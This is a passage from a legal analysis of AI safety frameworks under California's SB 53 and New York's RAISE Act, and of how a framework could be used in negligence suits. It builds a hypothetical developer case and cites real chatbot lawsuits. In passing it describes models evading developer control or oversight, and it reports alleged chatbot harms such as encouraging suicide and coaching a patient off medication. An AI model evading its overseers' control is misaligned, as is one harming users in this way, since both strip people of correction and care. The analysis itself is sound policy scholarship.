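In October 2023 a jury had convicted two of its managers. Derrick Clark, the vice-president for operations, was convicted of conspiracy, falsifying documents and obstruction, which included making misleading statements in a deposition, according to a Department of Justice news release. Shawn Mesner, the food safety superintendent, was convicted of conspiring to defraud customers and to mislead OSHA. Each received two years in prison. In June 2025 the Seventh Circuit upheld all of Clark's convictions and all but one of Mesner's,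 according to Bloomberg Tax's *Mill Officials’ Convictions Mostly Upheld in Explosion Case* (2025). The title of Casemine's commentary on the decision, *No Predicate, No Conspiracy*, suggests that the court overturned that conviction because the alleged conspiracy lacked an underlying crime.

Prosecutors could prove the false records more easily than the safety violations, because whether a worker cleaned a room on a particular day is a question of fact, while how often to clean it is partly a matter of judgment. The records charges also allowed prosecutors to seek longer prison terms and to charge individual managers.

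### Fair notice

The Constitution also requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to understand what it prohibits. In *United States v. Didion*, the company, Clark and a shift superintendent asked the trial court to dismiss several charges because the cleaning rule was too vague. The rule's phrase "determined best" does not specify how often a mill must clean or who decides. The prosecution went ahead, and the jury convicted Clark of conspiracy, a charge that incorporated the same rule.

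Vagueness matters less when a statute requires wilfulness. A manager who honestly thought weekly cleaning was best has a defence, but one who knew that it left dangerous layers of dust cannot easily claim that the rule surprised him. The rule on indoor dust collectors was also much clearer than the rule on cleaning.

A more basic objection to voluntary codes is that no government has required anyone to obey them. If breaking one were enough for a conviction, a private committee would in effect be writing criminal law. The defendant might never have seen the code, or might have had good reasons to reject it. Even when a code is well known, it may be unclear whom it applies to, as the argument over Baldwin showed.

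A prosecutor who uses a code to prove that a risk was known avoids most of this objection, because the homicide statute still defines the crime and the code is only evidence about the danger. It could have been fair to make Warner-Lambert's managers answer for the insurer's warning, whether or not they had to follow its recommendations. Consensus codes can also make the law clearer. In *National Oilseed Processors Ass'n*, according to Midpage's summary, OSHA had not given combustible dust a uniform definition, and the court accepted the agency's use of existing guidance and industry consensus standards in the meantime.

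The objection has more force in *Todesca*, because the manual was evidence of how a careful driver behaves, and ordinary carelessness was enough to convict. The company could hardly object that it did not know its own rule. Gauthier's instructions were less clear, because the manual required an alarm but his employer let him drive without one. A judge in such a case should give the usual caution that a manual is not law and also tell jurors to consider how the company applied the manual.

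Managers may also avoid reading codes if prosecutors can use them to prove knowledge. Under the Model Penal Code, a manager who does not know about a risk is not reckless. But if the danger is familiar throughout his trade, failing to notice it may be criminally negligent.

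## What California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require, 2025 to 2027

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and penalise them for departing from it. Ordinarily, a company does not break the law by breaking its own rules. Angelo Todesca's safety manual, for example, helped to convict the company, but only as evidence of careless driving.

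Governor Newsom approved SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and the law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed one version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a much weaker replacement three months later. The replacement copies most of SB 53's wording and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

### Which companies and which risks

Both laws cover "frontier models", general-purpose AI models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Under SB 53, the count includes later training as well as the original run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to refine it, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law applies.

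The heavier duties, including the duty to have a framework, apply only to a "large frontier developer". A frontier developer is large if it and companies under common control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still report serious incidents, publish basic information about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But each state's main penalty section covers only large developers, so it provides no fine for a smaller company that neglects these duties.

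A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

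Both laws exclude risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, the lawyer Michael Borgia emphasised that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call unforeseeable or immaterial.

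A framework therefore has to cover only a small part of the harm AI systems can do. If a chatbot encourages one user to hurt himself, his lawyer may find nothing about that danger in the developer's framework. The duty to report incidents is wider in one respect, because a developer must report losing control of a frontier model if even one person is injured as a result.

### What a framework must contain

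A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The developer must also describe how it uses outside assessors and protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. Other subjects include incident response, internal governance, updates to the framework, and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the developer's oversight.

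California's Act requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" these subjects. New York's version, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither Act sets a level of safety that a model must reach. One developer might promise to withhold any model that gives a beginner significant help with a biological weapon, while another might promise to withhold a model only if it could replace an expert. Both could comply by publishing their rules and following them.

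Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year but may change them at any time. After a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. A developer could apparently weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day, and publish and explain the change three weeks later. Anyone who read the published framework on release day would have relied on the old version.

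When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under the framework. If the report and the framework are both specific enough, outsiders can compare them to see whether the developer did what it promised.

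### The clause on outside standards

The first subject on both lists is how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. New York's legislature copied this phrase from California's law. Neither legislature named a standard, an edition or a standards body, whereas Nebraska adopted NFPA codes by number and year. A developer could therefore discuss NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and explain that it follows only part of the framework.

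A developer that promises to follow a particular standard must do so, because the law requires it to comply with its own framework. In effect, it has incorporated a private code by reference into rules that bind only itself, and the state's attorney general can enforce those rules. An auditor can check a commitment such as "we conform to ISO 42001", but "our approach draws on ISO 42001" commits the developer to very little. If the developer names a standard without its date, it is unclear whether a later edition applies automatically, a question that also arises with adopted fire codes.

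As written, the clause lets a developer describe the standards it likes and leave out the rest. Readers would learn more if developers also had to identify the main standards they rejected and explain why.

### Penalties for breaking one's own rules

California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework, does not publish or submit a required document, does not report an incident, or makes a prohibited false statement. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026). Three violations could cost a developer up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York. Neither Act explains how to count violations, so a developer that skipped the same test on five models might argue that it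 had committed only one.

These are small sums for the companies involved. A developer with revenue just above $500 million would pay at most about 0.2 per cent of that revenue for a first violation, and the largest developers would pay a much smaller share.

As with other companies' manuals, penalising a developer for breaking its own rules also gives it a reason to write undemanding or vague ones. Developers cannot avoid penalties by having no framework, because the law requires one. New York's requirement for detail should also discourage vagueness, since the state's attorney general can seek a penalty for a document too vague to comply with the Act. California's attorney general would find it harder to argue that a vague framework breaks the law, because even a general statement may describe how a developer "approaches" a subject.

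### False statements, redactions and confidential reports

Both states prohibit frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their frameworks. Both states exempt statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. Unlike a plaintiff suing for fraud, the attorney general does not have to prove reliance or harm.

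Developers may remove information from published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the removed material for five years. The published version may therefore omit the details that matter most in a dispute, such as the result that would stop a release, but the developer should still have them.

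Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both states exempt these summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents, from their public-records laws. Such an exemption is not a litigation privilege, so a court would have to decide separately whether an injured person could get the documents from the developer.

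California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, while New York requires a report within 72 hours of when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation of the Act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and may recover attorney's fees. New York's amended RAISE Act has no equivalent provision.

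### The stricter bills that came first

Both legislatures had earlier passed bills that required developers to be careful as well as describe their precautions. SB 1047, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces, would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent those harms.

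SB 1047 would also have required a developer's safety protocol to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. SB 53 has no such rule. For certain serious violations, such as those causing death, SB 1047 would have capped the penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

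Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and convened a group of experts to propose another policy (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). SB 53 followed from that group's report. California legislative staff described the bill as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch", and said it relies on transparency to ensure safety.

New York's bill changed later in the process. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required safeguards against unreasonable risks of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). It also prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes such as chemical or biological weapons, according to Hunton's *New York Passes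 the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57* reported maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with the duty to implement safeguards still in it. Counsel Stack's *Duties and obligations* (2026) gives its effective date as March 19, 2026. Its replacement became law on March 27, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026), and postponed the start to 2027. The stricter original therefore appears to have been in force for eight days.

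Both states abandoned a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk. Such a ban would have mattered in injury suits because it incorporates the common-law standard of care, like the New Jersey driving statute whose breach was conclusive. Under the present Acts, whether a developer followed its framework does not settle whether it was careless, because the framework may require more or less than reasonable care.

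### What the legislatures left to other law

Both Acts contain a savings clause. Section 5(c) of SB 53 makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, and adds that they "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The New York State Senate's *Duties and obligations* (2026) contains nearly identical wording in section 1424. Someone with a negligence claim against a developer therefore keeps it, even if the developer has met all its duties under the Act.

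These clauses are narrower than the one in the Occupational Safety and Health Act, because they keep the Acts from reducing existing rights but do not keep them from helping a plaintiff. A developer would need to find support elsewhere in the statute to use Cowen's argument against negligence per se.

Section 1427 of New York's RAISE Act provides that nothing in the Act creates a private right of action for violations. California's SB 53 has no such general statement, but it allows only the Attorney General to sue for its civil penalties. This limit casts doubt on whether a private person could sue directly for a breach of SB 53, but it does not address ordinary negligence suits.

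Section 1427 also leaves a developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. If a criminal used a model to attack a hospital's network, the developer could blame the criminal but would still have to persuade the court. Because the attorney general can recover a penalty for breaking a framework without proving that anyone was hurt, the provision suggests that New York's legislators expected disputes over injuries.

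Neither legislature specified whether a framework, or compliance with one, is evidence of due care. The findings that introduce each Act come closest to addressing the question. California's legislators found that the major developers had already established frameworks voluntarily "as an industry best practice". They also found that collective safety would depend in part on developers "taking due care in their development and deployment of frontier models", in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains both findings in almost the same words.

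A plaintiff could cite the first finding as official recognition that careful developers have frameworks, but it does not show that those developers agree on what a framework should contain. According to the same finding, not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. The second finding presupposes that developers should take due care, but it does not make the framework the measure of that care. Findings can help a court interpret an unclear provision, but they do not themselves impose duties.

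Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken the reasonable care the bill required would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and whether it was better or worse than those for comparably powerful models. The court would also have considered how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks. All these factors were to be "relevant but not conclusive".

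A developer would have only a weak argument that California's legislators left this passage out of SB 53 because they did not want courts to use frameworks in this way. The passage described how to apply a statutory duty of reasonable care, so it became unnecessary once the legislature dropped that duty. The savings clause also suggests that legislators meant to leave negligence law as it was, including its ordinary rules about evidence.

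### Enforcement, New York's rules and federal law

Outsiders may find it hard to judge how well developers comply. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised, combined form. New York's first annual report is due in January 2028. The public would learn more from a penalty suit, because a judge might have to decide what it means to "comply with" a framework full of general commitments.

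The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new state office make rules to implement it and consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to send the office their frameworks or information after an incident. The Act's examples all concern information, so the office would have difficulty using this power to require a particular safeguard. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. The office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day without a statement on file.

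In both states, a developer can choose to follow a federal law or guidance document on incident reporting instead of the state's reporting rules, if a state office has designated it as at least substantially equivalent to those rules. A developer that chooses the federal document and does not comply with it violates the state Act, even if the document is only guidance.

Federal law could also displace the state Acts. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. New York's amended Act has no similar clause, but valid federal law overrides conflicting state law anyway. To displace either Act, Congress would have to pass a statute, or an agency would have to make a rule under authority from Congress. A president cannot repeal either Act by executive order.

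The effect of any federal statute on injury suits would depend on its wording. If Congress replaced only the states' disclosure rules, a plaintiff could still sue for negligence and offer as evidence a framework that the developer had already published. If Congress also barred state negligence claims over catastrophic risks, as federal law barred the airbag claim in *Geier*, the savings clauses in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not preserve those claims, because a state cannot exempt its own law from federal preemption.

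## How a developer's safety framework could be used in court

Judges will have to apply the older law on codes, custom and company rules to decide what a jury may conclude from a developer's framework. A hypothetical case makes it easier to see how much each part of that law would help an injured person.

Suppose that a large developer called Larkfield promises in its framework that, before releasing any new frontier model, it will test whether the model gives a beginner substantial help in making a chemical weapon. It also promises to hold back any model that does until its safeguards block that help. In 2027 a vice-president releases a new model without this test because the test would take three weeks and a rival is about to launch. A man with no training in chemistry uses the model to make a toxic gas and releases the gas in a San Francisco railway station, killing four people and seriously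 injuring 60. Anna Ellis survives with damaged lungs and sues Larkfield for negligence in a federal court in California, which applies the state's negligence law and the Federal Rules of Evidence.

### Duty and causation

Larkfield will probably first argue that it had no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. OpenAI has made similar arguments in suits over a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people and wounded six. The accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had used ChatGPT beforehand. OpenAI said that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It later argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended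 their claims, and OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, November 25, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Ellis has a somewhat easier argument because she claims that Larkfield released a dangerous model without checking it, not that it should have spotted one dangerous customer among millions. Like the nursing home's alcohol policy in *Lev*, the framework cannot create a duty that Larkfield otherwise lacked. But it is good evidence that this kind of crime was foreseeable, because Larkfield had described it in advance.

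Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) go further in *Catastrophic Liability*. They think AI companies should be responsible for misuse in the same way that nuclear operators remain liable for harm third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. Nuclear power has its own liability legislation, though, so a judge in Ellis's case could consider the comparison but would not have to follow it.

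Causation is harder to prove, because Ellis has to show that the test would have exposed the danger, that Larkfield would then have blocked the help, and that the attacker would have failed without it. Suppose the jurors put the chance of the first at 80 per cent, the second at 90 per cent if the first is true, and the third at 60 per cent if the first two are. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 43 per cent. That is less than half, so Ellis loses.

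Ellis's expert could improve those odds by running the skipped test on the model that Larkfield released. If the model fails, the first figure rises to nearly 100 per cent and the total to about 54 per cent, which is just enough. If it passes, she will probably lose her claim about the test. Because the expert would need the released version, Ellis's lawyers should ask the court early on to order Larkfield to preserve it.

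The third figure depends on what else the attacker could have used. After the Florida shooting, OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual answers available "broadly across public sources on the internet" (Gold, 2026, *Florida attorney general launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT maker OpenAI*). Larkfield could make the same argument about its model's chemistry answers. Ellis would answer that a textbook does not correct a beginner's mistakes, and the attacker's conversations with the model would show whether the model had corrected any.

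### The framework as Larkfield's own statement

Ellis can easily get the framework admitted under Rule 801(d)(2), because it is Larkfield's own statement. The framework helps prove that Larkfield knew about the danger and thought the test was practical.

Courts differ on whether the broken promise is also evidence of carelessness. It is some evidence under *Lev* but not under Mitchell's rule in *Fonda*. A judge who follows *Danbois* would tell jurors to decide whether reasonable care required the test, and to disregard the promise if it demanded more than reasonable care. Larkfield could try to show that the test was an optional extra, but this would be hard if the vice-president's messages mentioned only the rival's launch date and nobody had suggested that the test was unnecessary.

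Larkfield might also object that it published a framework only because SB 53 required one, so the document is not a voluntary admission. That is partly right, but Larkfield chose the test.

### Company policies in the chatbot suits

Plaintiffs have begun to use AI companies' policies in this way, mostly in suits about suicide and violence. They rely more on rules for chatbot behavior than on frameworks for catastrophic risk.

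In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son's suicide. She argued that the company could have foreseen the harm and had failed to build in protections for minors. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let key claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as categorically protected speech. The judge did not decide whether her allegations were true. Hurwitz and Lu cite reports from January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle, on undisclosed terms and subject to the court's approval. They expect such early settlements to slow the development of precedent, even as companies change their practices to avoid further suits.

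*Raine v. OpenAI* is closer to Ellis's case. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine filed the suit in San Francisco in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing for its GPT-4o model into about a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of the chatbot, in a filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. A company's rules for its users can therefore become evidence that a user was at fault. Larkfield could not use that defence against Ellis, who had never used its model. In November 2026 Hindustan Times still listed the Raines' suit among those against OpenAI, and no court had yet decided whether their account of the testing was true.

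Bowen Wan's parents cite OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave, in their wrongful death lawsuit against the company. Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly designed a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication. The Model Spec makes refusing to reproduce copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives less authority to its guidance on medical advice. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, the family argues that OpenAI knew how to build a hard limit and should have built one here. OpenAI had not yet answered in court, but said it had since discontinued the model.

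The Model Spec is better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what was feasible. A system that can recognise a request for song lyrics may not be able to tell a dangerous change of dose from a sensible question about a prescription, so the family would need an engineer to explain why the same kind of limit would have worked.

Evidence of internal disputes may hurt a developer's defense more than its published rules do. Seven suits concern a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that killed eight people in February 2026. According to Newsmax's *Florida AG, Canada Suits Target ChatGPT After Mass Shootings* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's system had flagged the attacker's account in June 2025, that safety staff urged the company to tell the police, and that its leaders closed the account without doing so. OpenAI has since broadened its criteria for contacting the police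 and said it would refer the account under its current rules. Rule 407 would normally keep the new criteria from being used to prove negligence, but it does not cover what staff recommended before the shooting.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and in September the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop the company from training new models without independent oversight. He cited OpenAI's public disclosures about security incidents and public calls by its chief executive, Sam Altman, for the industry to slow down. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* quotes him as saying that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" such an order. But a statement that everyone should slow down is weak evidence that one company was careless, because a developer may sincerely want a rule that also binds its competitors and still think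 it reasonable to continue until there is one.

The number of suits is growing quickly. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight more attorneys general announced cases against OpenAI on October 14. The same week, the group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private suits that include negligence claims.

### Whether rivals' frameworks prove a custom

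Ellis would have a stronger case if other developers ran the test that Larkfield skipped. She could look for evidence in their frameworks, but the frameworks are hearsay if she offers them to prove what those companies do. An expert could rely on them, or employees of the other companies could testify. Ellis also needs evidence that the companies did what their frameworks promised. The transparency reports that SB 53 requires with each new model would help her expert check this.

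Four large developers published frameworks in 2025 that agreed on some points. OpenAI required safeguards before release if a model could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic used a similar threshold. Google DeepMind considered whether a model would help people with low to medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, and planned an internal review before any outside release. Meta said it would hold back a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack, and stop developing one that would uniquely make such an attack possible.

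An expert could fairly conclude from these documents that leading developers meant to test powerful models for this danger and to add safeguards where they found it. That would help Ellis, because Larkfield ran no tests. But the documents do not set a common test or pass mark. One evaluator may treat "meaningful" and "significant" help as the same threshold, while another may treat them as different ones. Not all the companies promised full testing for every minor update, so Larkfield might argue that its new model differed too little from the last one to need it. Ellis's lawyers would also have to check which versions of the documents were in force on the release date.

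Developers agreed even less about stopping work. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's 2025 framework had already let the company relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

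A plaintiff who argued in 2027 that careful developers pause would therefore have little custom to rely on. She could still use Anthropic's old pledge as evidence that a serious company had once thought a pause practical, though Anthropic would reply that it had never tried a long pause while its competitors continued development. These clauses also make custom a poor measure of care. If each developer may lower its precautions when a rival does, they can all end up with weaker precautions and still truthfully tell a jury that they followed industry custom.

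The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported group, may eventually produce firmer standards. Hurwitz and Lu note that its priorities include identifying best practices and supporting the development of standards. Its reports on testing and safeguards describe practices that are still developing. Because its members are AI companies, its recommendations also lack the balance of interests that ANSI requires. They would therefore be weak evidence for Larkfield if it had followed them, but good evidence for Ellis if it had not, because she could say that Larkfield fell short of what its own industry recommended.

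### A NIST or ISO standard through an expert

Hurwitz and Lu expect AI standards to enter injury suits mainly through expert witnesses. Jurors cannot easily judge for themselves how a company trained a model or designed its safeguards, but an expert can use a recognised standard to explain what competent development looks like.

Ellis's expert might choose NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. In it, NIST calls for organisations to evaluate a system's safety risks, but it lets them decide how much risk to tolerate and does not prescribe a chemical-weapons test. NIST's second draft of guidance on the misuse of powerful general-purpose models, published in January 2025, is narrower and more useful to Ellis. It advises developers to measure and manage the risk of misuse before release. Because it is a draft, it is poor evidence of consensus, but it is better evidence that Larkfield had an authoritative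 warning two years before it skipped the test.

Even if the judge let the jury hear passages from either document, Rule 702 would require the expert to explain how general advice about measuring risk leads to this particular test.

ISO 42001 is a standard for a company's management system, and an outside body can certify that the company meets it. Larkfield might show the jury its certificate. Ellis's expert could reply that a management system is supposed to ensure that planned tests happen, and that Larkfield skipped one. Hurwitz and Lu predict that such disputes will depend on documents and audit trails, and may resemble cases about corporate governance more than cases about one conversation with a chatbot. That would be expensive for Ellis, but it suits her claim because a decision to skip a test should leave records.

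They also expect arguments about whom a standard addresses. Suppose the attacker had used Larkfield's model through another company's chemistry-tutoring service. Larkfield would say that the service should have filtered its own users, and the service would say that it could not have tested the model as well as its maker could. Employers and press-brake manufacturers have had the same argument about guards. Where no standard fits, an expert may borrow one from software safety or cybersecurity, and the judge must decide whether it is close enough.

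### Negligence per se through the duty to comply

Ellis has to rely on SB 53 to raise California's presumption of negligence, because Larkfield's framework is not itself a statute. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own framework.

Parts of the test favour Ellis. The promise to run a chemical-weapons test before every release is specific, and nobody disputes that Larkfield broke it. The legislature was concerned about mass casualties from chemical weapons, and a chemical weapon harmed Ellis. If the gas had injured only ten people, Larkfield could argue that the harm fell outside the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. Ellis could answer that the Act deals with risks before anyone knows how many people they will hurt.

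The main difficulty with negligence per se is that the court would be adopting the developer's judgement instead of the legislature's. When a court borrows a statute that requires lights on a buggy, it accepts the legislature's decision about how much care people should take. But Larkfield, not California's legislature, made the decision about chemical-weapons tests. A competitor that had never promised the test could skip it without facing any presumption of negligence, even if its model was equally dangerous. The standard of care would then vary from one defendant to another, the result that worried the Wisconsin judges in *Marolla*.

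Ellis's best reply is that lawmakers sometimes give legal effect to a privately written plan, such as Welansky's building plans for the Cocoanut Grove. But Boston officials had approved those plans, whereas no official approves a developer's framework, and the Massachusetts court still treated the breach only as evidence. A California judge would probably treat Larkfield's broken promise the same way. Ellis would then lose the presumption but could still pursue her negligence claim.

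A plaintiff in New York would benefit from relying on a state statute, the RAISE Act, but the Act's denial of a private right of action would count against her. A judge could avoid weighing these two points by admitting the breach as some evidence of negligence.

### A false statement about the test

Suppose Larkfield falsely states in its transparency report for the new model that it completed the chemical-weapons test. California's attorney general could seek a penalty for this statement, but Ellis could not win a fraud claim, because she never read the report.

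Another party's reliance on the report might help Ellis. If the tutoring service switched off its own filter for chemical weapons because of the report, the false statement would have led to her injury through the service's decision. Under section 311 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person who carelessly gives false information may be liable to third parties whom he should expect to be endangered when someone acts on it. Ellis would need evidence from the tutoring service that it removed the filter because of the report.

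A vaguer report would be harder to challenge. A statement such as "We assessed chemical risks in line with industry standards" may be misleading without being plainly false, and its meaning depends on what those standards are. Hurwitz and Lu describe a similar dispute in litigation over Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system, where the parties have argued over whether Tesla's claims implied one of the higher levels of automation defined by an engineering society. AI developers have no comparable scale for how thoroughly they have tested a model, so a plaintiff will often need an expert just to establish what the developer claimed.

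### A weak framework, carefully followed

In a second version of the example, the facts are the same except that Larkfield's framework commits the developer only to asking each model 50 multiple-choice chemistry questions and holding back any that scores higher than a professional chemist. Larkfield asks the questions, and the model scores a little lower. Larkfield releases it, and the same attack follows.

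Because Larkfield did what it said it would do, Ellis can no longer argue that it broke a promise, breached SB 53's duty to comply, or made a false report. She still has her ordinary negligence claim, and the evidence about other developers and NIST becomes more important. An expert could testify that a multiple-choice quiz does not show whether a model can coach a beginner through a synthesis. The framework would still help Ellis prove that Larkfield knew about the danger.

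Larkfield would offer its compliance with the framework as evidence of care. This example supports Winters's objection to using company rules that way, because complying with such a weak framework shows little more than that Larkfield was consistent.

Kierans and colleagues rely on *The T.J. Hooper* to claim that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force through existing tort law". That decision lets Ellis's jury demand more than Larkfield's framework requires or its rivals do, but it does not give NIST's framework any special status. Jurors may decide that NIST asked too much or too little. In the same passage, the paper describes the framework as having "potential legal weight", which is more accurate and closer to what Hurwitz and Lu found in their survey. The difference matters because a developer that believes a standard has legal force may also believe that following it is enough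 to meet the standard of care.

Jurors could try to apply Hand's formula directly. Suppose a proper test would have cost $3 million, including the delay, and an attack like this one causes $2 billion in losses. If the test reduces the chance of an attack by 1 in 500, it prevents $4 million in expected losses, and Larkfield should have run it. If the reduction is only 1 in 5,000, the test prevents $400,000, which is less than it costs. Nobody has enough experience of such attacks to choose between those figures. Jurors will therefore be tempted to rely on what other developers do, even though those developers have no better information.

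Hurwitz and Lu leave open whether courts will treat a widely recognised framework as good enough in practice. They doubt that AI companies will get the deference doctors traditionally received, because AI engineers are not a licensed profession that regulates itself.

### The incentive not to look

If Larkfield had run the skipped test, seen a bad result and released the model anyway, that result would have been the best evidence in Ellis's case. By not testing, Larkfield avoided creating that evidence. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, which is especially worrying because the public depends on developers to find them.

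SB 53 partly counteracts the incentive to avoid testing, because a developer that has promised a test in its framework breaks the law by skipping it. But this applies only to tests the developer has promised, so a company afraid of the results can leave the most revealing ones out of its framework.

Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic about disclosure. They cite research on the nuclear industry, including work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of good governance can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. Both claims can be true, but of different companies. Good records help a developer that expects its models to pass a test. A developer that suspects its model will fail has the most need to run the test, but also the most to lose from a record of it.

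Ramakrishnan still defends negligence as the main basis for liability but would add, among other changes, a malfunction rule like the one in product liability. If a model behaves much as a person would in committing a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of the safety people can legitimately expect, the plaintiff could reach the jury without further proof of carelessness. Ellis could argue that a person who had coached the attacker would have been his accomplice. The rule would also reduce a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of its model's risks, because Ellis would not need Larkfield's test results to reach the jury. It would be harder to apply if the attacker had disguised his purpose and the model had answered what looked like ordinary chemistry questions.

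Strict liability would make Larkfield's care irrelevant to whether it is liable. Ramakrishnan cites two supporters of strict liability. Renee Henson would treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting, where catastrophic harm is concerned. Gabriel Weil proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages. Under such a rule, Ellis would mainly have to prove that the model caused her injury. The framework might still matter to punitive damages, because a company that knowingly skipped its own safety test looks more blameworthy than one that made an honest mistake.

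Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability takes too little account of the benefits a model brings to people other than its developer. Suppose a model is worth $100 million to the public and causes $60 million in expected harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent, while the developer earns only $40 million from it. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $20 million by releasing the model, although the public would be better off with it. Under negligence law, a careful developer would release it and the victims would bear the losses. Leaving those losses with the victims is a drawback of his approach, and a compensation fund would deal with it better than either rule. He also concludes that liability after the event is not enough and government bodies or neutral experts should check developers' work before anyone is hurt.

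### Prosecuting Larkfield

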